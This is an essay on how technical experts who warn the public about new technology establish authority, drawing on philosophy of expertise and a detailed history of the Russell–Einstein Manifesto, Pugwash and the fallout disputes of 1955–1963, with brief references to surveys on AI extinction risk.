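# The authority of technical experts who warn the public about new technology

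## What an expert warning asks the public to accept

A public warning is a statement in which technical experts tell the public, or governments at large, that a technology threatens serious harm. Scientists and engineers have often issued such warnings, sometimes about technology they helped to build. The best-known cases range from the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, on nuclear weapons, to the one-sentence statement of 2023 that put human extinction among the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Experts have also warned about gene splicing, greenhouse gases and laboratory work on viruses. They ask their audience to believe what they say about the technology and to accept that they are the people to say it. A warning's basis of authority is the reason it gives, openly or by implication, for believing or heeding the people who issue it.

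Most listeners cannot check the technical part of an expert's warning. Someone without training in radiation biology cannot work out how many cancers a given dose will cause, so they judge the person making the claim instead. Plato raised this difficulty in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded in the 1980s that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, and many later writers have tried to show that it need not be.

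### Judging the claimant

Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) considers a hard version of the problem, in which a layperson who will remain a layperson hears two apparent experts contradict each other. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence this listener might use: the arguments the two experts give, other experts' agreement with one side, third parties' appraisals of the two experts (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

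An expert's arguments are of limited help to listeners, because much of the case consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth listeners cannot determine. But listeners can still see how experts respond to each other. If one answers every objection and the other repeatedly leaves objections unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more, though polished speakers can seem better informed than they are.

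Agreement is what a long list of signatures displays, and Goldman uses a little probability theory to show that it can be worth nothing. Suppose expert A endorses a hypothesis H. How far a listener should move toward H depends on a ratio: the chance that A would endorse H if it were true, divided by the chance that A would endorse it if it were false. When expert B joins A, the ratio becomes

[P(A | H) / P(A | not H)] × [P(B | A, H) / P(B | A, not H)]

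where P(B | A, H) is the chance that B endorses H, given that A does and that H is true. If B is a disciple who repeats whatever A says, both chances in the right-hand bracket equal 1, and B adds nothing. The same holds for a B who follows A only 40 per cent of the time, so long as B is just as likely to follow when A is wrong as when A is right. To put invented numbers on it, an expert whose word is worth a ratio of 4 is still worth 4 with a hundred disciples. One colleague who endorses A's true claims nine times in ten, and A's mistakes only three times in ten, raises the figure to 12. So the thing to know about a letter with a thousand signatures is how many of the signers worked through the argument themselves. Sandman (2017), in *Expert Disagreement*, writing as a consultant on risk communication, thinks that most expert opinion is second-hand.

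Bias that comes from an expert's interests is much easier to detect than bias that a whole field shares. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. When a whole field shares a bias, the colleagues who back up a claim have the bias too.

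Goldman suspects that track records are the best evidence of expertise. Ordinary people could not have assessed an astronomer's claim in 2000 that the sun would be eclipsed over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check it. People who repeatedly get such predictions right clearly know something. Experts who issue public warnings have few earlier successes to show, because the harm they describe usually has no precedent. If governments act and the harm never comes, outsiders cannot tell the warning from a false alarm.

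*No Trespassing!*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, argues that philosophers should abandon the problem of how laypeople can choose between disagreeing experts, because attempts to solve it will not reliably give a doubtful listener a better justified judgement. That seems too strong when one side has an obvious conflict of interest, but about right when both sides have good credentials and no apparent conflict.

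Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more hopeful. She wanted criteria that anyone with a high-school education and a web browser could apply. To judge expertise, the listener uses a ranking of eight levels, from laypeople through scientists outside the field to active researchers and the field's leaders, with the weight of testimony rising steeply near the top. To judge honesty, the listener looks for conflicts of interest, past fraud, cherry-picked data and misrepresentation of opponents. The third test is epistemic responsibility, which means answering to other inquirers. A speaker can fail it by repeating a claim after others have refuted it, as when a denier of evolution says there are no transitional fossils, hears a palaeontologist list half a dozen ancestors of the whale, and then repeats the claim. A listener can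 notice this failure without knowing any palaeontology. Finally, the listener checks for a consensus of trustworthy experts, using literature reviews, surveys of specialists and reports from leading scientific bodies.

Anderson's worked example is climate change, where the science had settled, and two of her criteria fit awkwardly with warnings about something new. She counts it against scientists if they go to the press before making their case to other experts, and she advises laypeople to suspend judgement until a consensus forms. People who warn early often go to the press first, and they almost always speak before there is a consensus. A critic raised a related objection, that a web search on supply-side economics turns up no clear report of a consensus. Anderson replied that this reveals a democratic deficit, and that knowledgeable citizens ought to supply better sources. She may be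 right, but listeners still have to decide before those sources exist.

### Four claims in one warning

Suppose twelve geneticists publish this warning: "We have bred mosquitoes that pass an altered gene to almost all their offspring. If they escape, they will spread across the continent within ten years. Nobody should run that risk. Governments must ban every field release."

The statement about the offspring is a factual claim about the technology, and the geneticists' training fully qualifies them to make it. They bred the insects and counted the offspring, and another laboratory could do the same.

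The ten-year spread is a forecast based on genetics, mosquito ecology, weather, shipping and guesses about what people would do once they noticed. Training in genetics helps only partly with such a forecast, and much of the other relevant training is held by specialists in other fields.

Calling something "a risk nobody should run" means judging it unacceptable, which requires weighing damage to ecosystems against the malaria deaths that such insects might prevent. A geneticist in a city without malaria and a parent in a village with it could accept every number in the warning and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. Anderson writes that scientists have "no special expertise on these value judgments", and Sandman takes the same view of policy questions.

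The ban is a policy recommendation. Whether it would work depends on law and enforcement, and on whether the research would move to another country. A licence or a trial on a remote island might work better, and nothing in genetics rules out either.

So technical training supports the factual claim and part of the forecast, but the experts sign their names to all four claims. Even on the forecast, experts can disagree widely. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers in a 2023 survey estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, so at least half of them said 5 per cent or less while a minority gave very high figures.

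### How much evidence is enough

The division is less clean than the mosquito example makes it look, because accepting a statement of fact also involves a value judgement. Richard Rudner made the classic argument for this in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Anyone would want more certainty that a medicine contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered in passing what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

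Carl Hempel later called this chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) showed that it arises early in research. Her example is research on whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals get cancer without any dose, so researchers need a threshold for calling the difference between dosed and undosed animals significant. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed effects. Reducing both errors requires a better experiment, such as one with more animals. False alarms burden the industries that release the chemical, while missed effects harm the people exposed to it. Whoever sets the threshold therefore takes a position on how to weigh these harms, even if they just use the default in their statistics software.

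Some philosophers, including Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, replied that weighing the consequences of error is not the scientist's job. They held that the scientist reports how probable the hypothesis is and leaves the rest to whoever uses the result. Rudner had already argued that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument, but repairs it and defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Douglas's reply is more convincing for public warnings. People act on what scientists affirm in public, and the officials who must weigh the consequences never see the small choices made within a study, such as how to treat a borderline measurement or where to set a threshold.

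Experts who say they cannot rule out a catastrophe have set a low threshold for speaking, because they think missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They are entitled to that view, but a listener who would lose a livelihood to a false alarm may set a higher threshold without having misunderstood anything. Experts can at least say separately how likely they think the catastrophe is and how likely it must be before they warn, so that people who reject their threshold can still use their estimate. The threshold depends on values, but Hempel held, and Douglas agrees, that value judgements have no bearing on whether a given piece of evidence confirms a hypothesis.

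### Advocates, brokers and trespassers

The last issue is how experts behave when they go beyond the facts, as nearly all who issue warnings do. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Roger Pielke sets out the scheme of his book *The Honest Broker* (2007), which sorts experts by what they do to the range of choices open to a decision-maker. An issue advocate tries to narrow the range, often to a single option. An honest broker tries to clarify or widen it, much as a travel website shows the available flights without picking one. Pielke also describes the pure scientist, who wants no contact with policy, and the science arbiter, who answers officials' factual questions.

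Pielke regards advocacy as part of a healthy democracy, but he objects to the stealth issue advocate, who argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science. By this standard, the twelve geneticists are issue advocates, and respectable ones as long as they present the ban as their preference. They would be stealth advocates if they wrote that "the science demands a ban". Pielke adds that one person can rarely act as an honest broker on a heated subject, and that committees do it better. Critics doubt the ideal itself. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), starts from the view that all analysis serves some constituency. It argues instead for the thoughtful partisan, who admits to a side and still tries to help solve the common problem.

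Nathan Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, worries about competence more than candour. Epistemic trespassers are experts in one field who pass judgement in another where they lack expertise. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against atomic weapons. Pauling later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When doctors ran trials and found no such effect, he accused them of fraud. Makers of vitamin tablets paid for his campaign for vitamin C.

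Cases like Pauling's are easy to recognise. Trouble comes more often from what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields at once. The mosquito forecast is one, as is nearly every forecast in a public warning. Ballantyne considers three defences that an expert might offer for trespassing on another field: that the other field has nothing relevant to add, that the expert's own evidence already settles the matter, and that the expert's skills carry over. He finds that these defences rarely work. Psychologists have found that skills transfer well between similar tasks and poorly between distant ones, and that people who know little about a field also tend not to notice how little they know. Ballantyne advises experts to learn the other field, keep to narrower questions, or work with people in that field. Experts can also speak conditionally. A geneticist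 may properly say that the gene will cross the continent if the ecologists are right about how far these insects fly.

The difficulty is that someone has to draw the boundaries between fields. Noah Smith raised this on his blog, Noahpinion, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* His title suggests that a profession can also wrongly claim a question as its own and treat everyone else as an intruder. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, hold that outsiders are justified in weighing in more often than most philosophers allow, provided they also know how and to whom to defer.

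In AI, it can be hard to decide who counts as an expert on the danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that 63 per cent were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources. The paper attributes much scepticism about AI risk to unfamiliarity with the safety literature, and argues that skill in building AI does not make someone an expert on its safety. The correlation between unfamiliarity and scepticism fits that explanation, but it could also arise because researchers who think a danger is remote have little reason to read about it.

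### What speakers offer as grounds

People who cannot check a claim need some other reason to accept it. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, quotes Jean Goodwin's description of the appeal to expert authority as a "blackmail and bond transaction". The speaker relies on the general norm that people should respect expertise, and in return gives citizens a way to assess the speaker and a reason for trust. Eight kinds of reason recur in public warnings.

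- *Expert knowledge* is the basis that the speakers understand the technical facts better than the audience can. Opponents grant the facts and point out that the forecast, the judgement and the policy lie outside the speakers' field, or they find someone with an equal degree who disagrees.
- *Inside access* is the basis that the speakers have seen things in a laboratory or company that outsiders cannot see. Since outsiders cannot see them, they cannot confirm them either, and the employer can say that the speaker saw only one corner of the work or left with a grudge.
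- *Maker's responsibility* is the basis that those who helped create a technology have a duty to speak about its dangers. The retort is to ask why they built it, and why some of them are still building it. A cynic will add that calling a product dangerous is a way of calling it powerful.
- *Independence* is the basis that the speakers gain nothing, in money, power or party advantage, if the public believes them. Critics go looking for grants, donors and voting records, and they usually find something.
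- *Costly commitment* is the basis that the speakers have given something up, such as a line of research, a job or shares, in line with their own warning. Opponents call the loss small or temporary, or say that fame repaid it. Even a heavy sacrifice proves sincerity only, and sincere people make mistakes.
- *Agreement* is the basis that most or all qualified experts say the same thing. One can attack it by producing dissenters, by disputing who counts as qualified, or by treating the signers as Goldman's disciples.
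- *Procedure* is the basis that a conclusion came out of a body with known rules for membership, review and dissent. The attack falls on whoever chose the members and wrote the rules.
- *Shared standing* is the basis that the speakers talk as human beings or citizens, or with broad public backing, and claim no special rank. It invites the reply that their opinion then counts for no more than anyone else's, and that they would not be on the front page without their titles.

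*Checkable evidence* is data or reasoning that outsiders can test for themselves, which reduces the need to trust the speaker. But few outsiders have the time or equipment to test it, so the audience often ends up trusting whoever did the checking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct meant to make safety claims easier to verify. It includes transparency, regular audits of the researchers' own uncertainty, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break a system or a claim.

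The choice of experts can strengthen one basis for trusting a warning while weakening another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, 269 of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. That experience makes them qualified, but a sceptic can object that they had already built their careers on studying AI risk. Only nine worked at frontier AI companies, which makes the panel hard to accuse of industry influence but also means it had little inside access.

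### When the audience distrusts the speakers

All of these bases work fairly well on an audience that already likes the speakers. They are harder to rely on in a low-trust setting, where much of the audience suspects the speakers' motives or allegiance before hearing the argument. Anderson reports an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89 per cent of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted the author as a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, compared with 23 per cent of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When an author with the same credentials called the risk low, the figures were 51 and 86 per cent. Many of these people judged the expert by the conclusion. Sandman advises reaching sceptics through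 an expert who leans their way, and Anderson likewise expects an evangelical preacher to move conservative Christians on climate more than Al Gore could.

Three questions therefore serve as the test for every historical case. First, in a low-trust setting, did opponents have to answer the content of the warning, for example with a rival calculation, or was it enough to discredit the speakers, for example by listing the signers' political affiliations? Second, did support hold across political camps? Evidence for this includes polls, votes and the mix of later signatories. Third, did institutions such as courts, regulators and academies continue to rely on the source after the attacks began?

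The three questions test whether experts kept their authority despite distrust, not whether their warnings were true, so a mistaken warning could pass all three. Most warnings also rest on several bases of authority at once, so a single case seldom shows which one sustained the expert's authority. The evidence is much stronger for a basis that held up in several dissimilar disputes.

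## The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and the fallout warnings, 1955–1963

The scientists who built the atomic bomb first warned their own governments about it in secret. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to plan for international control of the weapon. Churchill feared that Bohr would leak secrets to Moscow and, in McGowan's account, told his science adviser that Bohr ought to be confined. In June 1945 James Franck and six colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory advised against a surprise attack on Japan. The Franck Report proposed first showing the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island, since an unannounced attack would make other countries distrust any American offer of an arms agreement. It argued that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" could prevent such an agreement (quoted in Stimson Center,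 *The Russel-Einstein Manifesto*, 2019).

The government put the idea of a demonstration to four senior physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the bomb at Los Alamos. They saw no acceptable alternative to military use, and added that they had "no claim to special competence" in political and military questions. In July Leo Szilárd, one of Franck's co-authors, organized a petition in which he and 69 colleagues asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms of surrender. The petition went up through army channels, and Truman never saw it. People outside the project could not press the government to answer because they did not know that the bomb existed.

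### Oppenheimer loses his clearance

Dissent remained risky after the bomb became public knowledge. In October 1949, weeks after the US learned of the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Truman went ahead anyway. In December 1953 the AEC suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and in April and May 1954 a three-man board heard the case against him. Most of the charges concerned his communist friends and relatives of the 1930s and 1940s, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

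Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, testified that he would "feel personally more secure" if public matters rested in other hands. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his security clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four to one. The US government annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

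The hearing showed that authority based on inside access is vulnerable because the government can take the access away. It also showed American scientists that officials might treat advice against a weapon as evidence of disloyalty, which could let them discredit the adviser without debating the weapon.

### A fishing boat and a broadcast

On 1 March 1954, the US exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. It was a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive dust from the explosion, known as fallout, landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew later died.

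The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944 once it was clear that Germany had no bomb, explained the new bomb to British television viewers that April. Rotblat (1998) recalls in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement* that he repeated the official account, which was that the hydrogen bomb had a vastly greater blast than the Hiroshima bomb but produced very little more radioactivity. Some months later a Japanese scientist, Yasushi Nishiwaki, gave him measurements taken on the *Lucky Dragon* that contradicted this account. Rotblat worked out that the bomb must have a third stage, a layer of uranium that the fusion reaction splits, which multiplies the radioactivity nearly as much as the blast. The British government tried to stop him from publishing this, but he did, and it became a news sensation. He had worked without access to the design, and other physicists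 could take the same readings and repeat his reasoning, so the paper is an early example of checkable evidence in this field.

As he worked, Rotblat kept the philosopher Bertrand Russell informed. Russell was 82 and had won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1950. On 23 December 1954 he gave a BBC radio talk called "Man's Peril". McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement* puts the audience at more than six million. Russell then began turning the talk into a joint declaration.

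### Signatures from both sides

In February 1955 Russell asked Albert Einstein whether "six men of the very highest scientific repute" might sign a statement, which he thought would be useless if all the signers came from one camp. Andrew Bone, drawing on Russell's letters in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s* (2001), quotes him as insisting that the signatories should have "no common political complexion". Einstein agreed that Russell might include "politically tinged" people such as Frédéric Joliot-Curie if people from the other side balanced them.

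Joliot-Curie had won a Nobel Prize for chemistry, but he was also a member of the French Communist Party and president of the World Peace Council, which followed the Soviet line. France's atomic energy commission had dismissed him in 1950 over his politics, according to the Nuclear Museum. Russell told Time that he valued Joliot-Curie's support because he was "a noted Communist".

Russell sent the draft to Einstein on 5 April with a list of 15 proposed signatories. Einstein replied on 11 April that he was "gladly willing to sign", and he died on 18 April. Russell heard the news from the pilot on a flight from Rome to Paris and assumed the plan had collapsed, but Einstein's letter was waiting at his Paris hotel.

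Only five of the 15 signed, and Bone's account of the refusals shows how the Cold War affected who did. Harold Urey, an American Nobel laureate in chemistry, wrote that he did not object to communists from communist countries but disliked those from democratic ones. The Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn said that the eastern side had misused "peace resolutions" as propaganda. Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission, thought that signing beside so many communists and easterners would damage a declaration he was preparing with Max Born. Born raised similar doubts, which Russell apparently mistook for a refusal, although Born was willing to sign. None of the Soviet, Chinese and Indian scientists whom Russell approached signed. He recruited others to fill the list, including Rotblat, the American chemist Linus Pauling and the geneticist Hermann Muller.

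Politics also shaped the manifesto's wording. Russell did not think a ban on nuclear weapons would work, since both sides would build them again as soon as war broke out. He still added a paragraph welcoming a ban as a first step, and admitted to Muller that he had done so "to conciliate Communist opinion". Muller signed on condition that a footnote recorded his reservation. Joliot-Curie pressed for further changes until the eve of publication, but Russell could no longer alter the text without losing Einstein's signature, so Joliot-Curie got footnotes as well. In a chapter of *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (edited by Kraft and Sachse, 2020), Geoffrey Roberts traces the manifesto's call for an international conference of scientists to Joliot-Curie's earlier insistence, citing Sandra Butcher's *The Origins of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (2005).

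Russell released the manifesto at Caxton Hall in London on 9 July 1955. He had booked a small room, but the event filled the largest one. He asked Rotblat to take the chair in case reporters raised technical questions, because Rotblat was the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Roberts writes that the political mix of the signatories caught the reporters' attention. Russell told them that none of the replies he had received was unsympathetic, though this was too favorable a description of the replies from Urey, Siegbahn and Hahn.

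### "As human beings" and "the men who know most"

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) presents its signatories as "members of the species Man, whose continued existence is in doubt", rather than as members of any nation, continent or creed. It ends with an appeal "as human beings, to human beings". This suited their audience, because a listener who distrusted communists, Americans or professors could still accept that the signatories, as fellow humans, had a stake in survival.

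The middle of the text, however, relies on expert knowledge, because judging how far radioactive dust will drift takes more than shared standing. The signatories report that "the best authorities are unanimous" that a war with hydrogen bombs might quite possibly end the human race. They had found no sign that experts' views on this depended on "their politics or prejudices". The views seemed to depend only on how much each expert knew, and the signatories found that "the men who know most are the most gloomy".

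The manifesto's appeal to a common humanity, which gives readers reason to disregard who is speaking, conflicts with its sentence about gloomy experts, which ranks speakers by knowledge. The manifesto also claims that politics does not colour the experts' judgement and that the best of them agree. It supports these claims only with the phrase "so far as our researches have revealed", and it names no experts and gives no figures. The claim about gloomy experts is also too easy to defend, since one can always conclude that a cheerful expert must know less.

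Expert knowledge of nuclear weapons did not always make scientists gloomy about them. Hardly anyone alive knew more about hydrogen bombs than Teller, who had helped to invent the design that the US tested. Yet through the 1950s and into the 1960s he argued that the West needed more and better weapons, that test fallout was a trivial hazard, and that a country with good shelters could survive a nuclear war. Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel laureate in physics who had played a central part in the wartime project, sided with him on testing. Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi had access to the same secrets and had advised against building the hydrogen bomb at all. These experts' disagreement over policy had a great deal to do with how they saw the Soviet Union.

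The signatories' claim is stronger if limited to physical effects, because physicists differed much less about the blast and heat of a 15-megaton bomb than about whether to build one. But forecasting extinction required meteorology, medicine and agriculture as well as physics, so most of the signatories were trespassers, in Ballantyne's sense, on at least part of the question. In 1975 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that humanity would probably survive the worldwide after-effects of a 10,000-megaton war.

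The signatories were careful to say that no expert called the worst results certain, only possible. The National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* interprets the manifesto as holding that responsibility in the nuclear age requires assuming the worst case. That is a defensible threshold for issuing a warning when the whole species could be lost, but the manifesto gives no probability estimate for readers with a different threshold. The signatories then turn to politics, in which they had no special training, and assert that nuclear weapons "will certainly be employed" in any future world war and that mankind must therefore renounce war. Russell himself was less certain than this suggests. In December 1955 he wrote, in a paper he did not publish, that the world owed the preservation of peace to the existence of nuclear weapons on both sides.

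### Suspicion on both sides

Born and Hahn tried to win over a distrustful audience by leaving out communists, whom Russell had included. On 15 July, six days after Russell released his manifesto at Caxton Hall, Nobel laureates meeting at Lindau issued a similar declaration from the island of Mainau in Lake Constance. Its 18 sponsors were all of Western outlook. Leopold Infeld, the Polish physicist who had signed Russell's text, had told Born that an initiative by Western scholars without known communists would matter most. Russell publicly regretted the absence of communist names but signed the declaration the following January.

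Infeld had a point, because a Western reader could dismiss Russell's list by pointing to Joliot-Curie but could not dismiss the Mainau list that way. However, the Mainau declaration could not show that people on both sides accepted the same facts, and it did not lead to a meeting between them.

Russell's record of opposing communism protected his list of signatories. He had attacked Bolshevism in print since 1920, had written for a series of anti-communist booklets that the British Foreign Office subsidised, and had seemed willing in the late 1940s to coerce the Soviet Union over atomic weapons. When an American group asked him in 1954 to withdraw a tribute to Einstein because of its sponsors, he answered that everybody knew he was "at least as hostile to communism as Senator McCarthy". He fits Sandman's advice to use a messenger who leans the audience's way, but his record did not satisfy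 everyone. The philosopher Sidney Hook, once a friend, told him that communists were using his name as a weapon against the United States.

Suspicion lasted well beyond the manifesto. The conference it had called for became a series, named after the Canadian village of Pugwash, where the scientists first met. The US Senate's internal security subcommittee, which investigated subversion, had its staff prepare an analysis, *The Pugwash Conferences*. In 1995, when the Pugwash organisation and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize, the conservative group Eagle Forum published *Perpetuating Pugwash Brainwash*, which attacked the series' first patron, the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, for his "fawning attitude" towards the Soviet Union.

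The critics had reason to be suspicious. Kraft and Sachse describe how communist governments chose their delegates for political reliability, briefed them before each meeting and debriefed them afterwards. Rotblat recalls that at the first conference a Soviet interpreter named Vladimir Pavlichenko added party propaganda to his leader's speech. Eugene Rabinowitch, a Chicago biophysicist born in St Petersburg, told him bluntly that this was not quite what the speaker had said, and gave the correct translation himself.

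### What Pugwash did in private

The first conference met in July 1957 at Eaton's house in Nova Scotia. The participants were seven Americans, three Soviets, three Japanese, two Britons, two Canadians, and one each from Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland. Russell, too frail to travel, sent a recorded message. The British physicist Eric Burhop had done much of the preparation, but the organisers left him off the list of participants because he was known to be far to the left, and he attended as staff. The organisers expected the meeting to break down, but the 22 participants broadly agreed on the hazards of nuclear energy, on arms control and on the responsibilities of scientists, and set up a committee to continue the work.

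Rotblat credited the Pugwash participants' shared training. They knew one another's published work, trusted one another's scientific integrity, and tried to treat political questions as matters for analysis. Kraft and Sachse, however, call the idea that scientists can shed their national loyalties a myth, though one that Pugwash needed, and note that delegates postured along bloc lines at every meeting. The Soviet delegates' closeness to their government made them suspect in the West but also useful, because what they heard went straight to people with power. Western delegates could criticise their governments freely but at first had much less influence with them.

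That changed as Western officials came to see the conferences as a channel to Moscow. By the early 1960s the participants included Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who advised the US government, and Jerome Wiesner, who became Kennedy's science adviser. The British Foreign Office began suggesting guests and topics to Rotblat, and one official complained in a letter that it was difficult to get him "to pay any attention to what we think". Rotblat resisted Moscow as well. When the Soviet government invited Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow, he blocked it as an obvious propaganda exercise. Alexander Topchiev, the head of the Soviet group, had presented the invitation, but he afterwards took Rotblat aside and thanked him for opposing it. Topchiev knew that the channel would be useless to both sides if the West stopped believing in it.

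Unlike the manifesto, the conferences were closed and by invitation only, and they depended on trust among a few people with political contacts. Organisers of dialogues between Chinese and Western AI scientists later followed this pattern. The public did not need to believe the participants, and mostly did not know what they had said.

That secrecy makes their influence hard to judge. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, think that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may have influenced policy directly. They also warn that many of the relevant papers remain classified. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* makes a stronger claim, crediting Pugwash with a "crucial role" in the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

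The best-documented Pugwash idea from those years suggests more caution, because it concerned a problem that the treaty did not solve. At the London conference of September 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations, soon known as black boxes, which would detect underground tests without foreign inspectors. Khrushchev took up the proposal in a letter to Kennedy that December and offered to accept three such stations on Soviet soil. But the two governments still could not agree on how many inspections to add, and they settled for a treaty that did not ban underground tests.

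### Pauling's petition

Linus Pauling's public appeal was much narrower than Russell's. He drafted it in May 1957 with the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon, after a speech at Washington University in St Louis. The signers urged an international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs. They stated that every test spread radioactive material over the whole world, and that every added amount of radiation damaged health and would increase the number of seriously defective children in later generations. They said they were speaking out because "as scientists we have knowledge of the dangers involved" and therefore a special responsibility to make those dangers known. This resembles maker's responsibility, but it is based on knowledge of a danger that few of the signers had helped to create.

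About 2,000 American scientists signed Pauling's appeal within weeks. In January 1958 he presented it to the United Nations with 9,235 signatures from more than 40 countries, and the total later passed 11,000. So many signatures were hard to ignore, but critics could easily question their value, as organisers of climate petitions found decades later. In June 1957 President Eisenhower had remarked that many of the scientists in the argument seemed to be outside their own field of competence, and that it looked almost like an organised affair. Most of the signers had indeed never studied the effects of radiation. On Goldman's reasoning, a chemist who signed because he trusted Pauling added nothing to the evidence.

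Scientists who studied radiation disagreed about the harm from very small doses. Doctors knew that large doses caused leukaemia and mutations. Nobody could directly observe the effects of the tiny doses that fallout delivered, so scientists had to assume either that there was a threshold below which radiation did no harm, or that harm shrank in proportion to the dose without ever reaching zero. In 1957 the geneticist Edward Lewis compared leukaemia rates among Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors, radiologists and patients who had received X-ray treatment, and concluded that the data fitted proportional harm and gave no sign of a threshold.

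People who agree that harm is proportional to dose can still describe it in opposite ways. If testing raised everyone's chance of getting leukaemia in a given year by one in a million, no individual would have much reason to worry, but there would be almost 3,000 additional cases a year among the nearly 3 billion people alive in 1957. Teller and his colleague Albert Latter emphasized the individual risk in *Life* magazine in February 1958, comparing the danger of worldwide fallout to that of being an ounce overweight or smoking one cigarette every two months. Teller also held that nobody had proved any harm from such doses. Pauling, who debated him on television that month, emphasized the total number of victims. Much of the argument was therefore about whether it is acceptable to impose a tiny risk on everyone without their consent, which no measurement could decide. Accepting the biological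 evidence did not require opposing the tests. Muller, who had won his Nobel Prize for proving that X-rays cause mutations, accepted in 1955 that the tests would damage future generations but thought them defensible if the West's security required them.

In the fallout dispute, opponents had to answer the content of the warning, which they had seldom needed to do with the manifesto, but they also attacked Pauling's loyalty. In June 1960 the Senate internal security subcommittee, with Thomas Dodd presiding, summoned him and asked how he had gathered so many signatures. The senators suspected that a communist organisation had gathered them for him. Pauling was willing to discuss the signers, whose names were already on file at the UN, but Dodd demanded the names of the people who had collected the signatures. Pauling refused, saying that his conscience would not let him expose idealistic young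 people to reprisals. He refused again in October, at the risk of prison for contempt of Congress. The subcommittee backed down from a contempt charge but published a report portraying him as the leading scientific name in communist peace campaigns.

Pauling's willingness to go to prison showed that he was sincere, but it was not evidence that the 10,000 scientists who signed his petition were right about leukaemia. A petition relies on its number of signatures, so the obvious way to attack it is to ask where they came from.

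### The Baby Tooth Survey

Meanwhile, some of the same people in St Louis had started to collect evidence. In 1958 Commoner, other scientists and local citizens founded the Committee for Nuclear Information to give the public facts about fallout and let them decide about testing. In Pielke's terms, it aimed to be an honest broker, though several of its founders plainly opposed the tests.

Its best-known project measured strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions with a half-life of about 29 years. Strontium is chemically similar to calcium, so it passes from grass to cows to milk, and then into children's bones and teeth. The AEC had been measuring strontium-90 in human bone since 1953, in a programme it at first kept secret, but bone samples come mostly from the dead. Milk teeth can be collected from healthy children, who shed them at around six or seven. The crown of a milk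 tooth forms before birth and in the first year or so of life, so it preserves a record of the strontium in the mother's and baby's diet at that time.

The Baby Tooth Survey began in December 1958, and the physician Louise Reiss directed it for its first three years. Parents mailed in a tooth with a card giving the child's date of birth, where the mother had lived during pregnancy and the baby's first year, and whether the baby had drunk breast milk or formula. The child got a badge that read "I gave my tooth to science". A single tooth contained too little strontium-90 to measure reliably, so the laboratory grouped teeth of the same type from children with similar birth dates and diets, ground them up and measured each batch. Schools, churches, libraries and dentists helped collect teeth, and by 1970 the survey had about 320,000 teeth.

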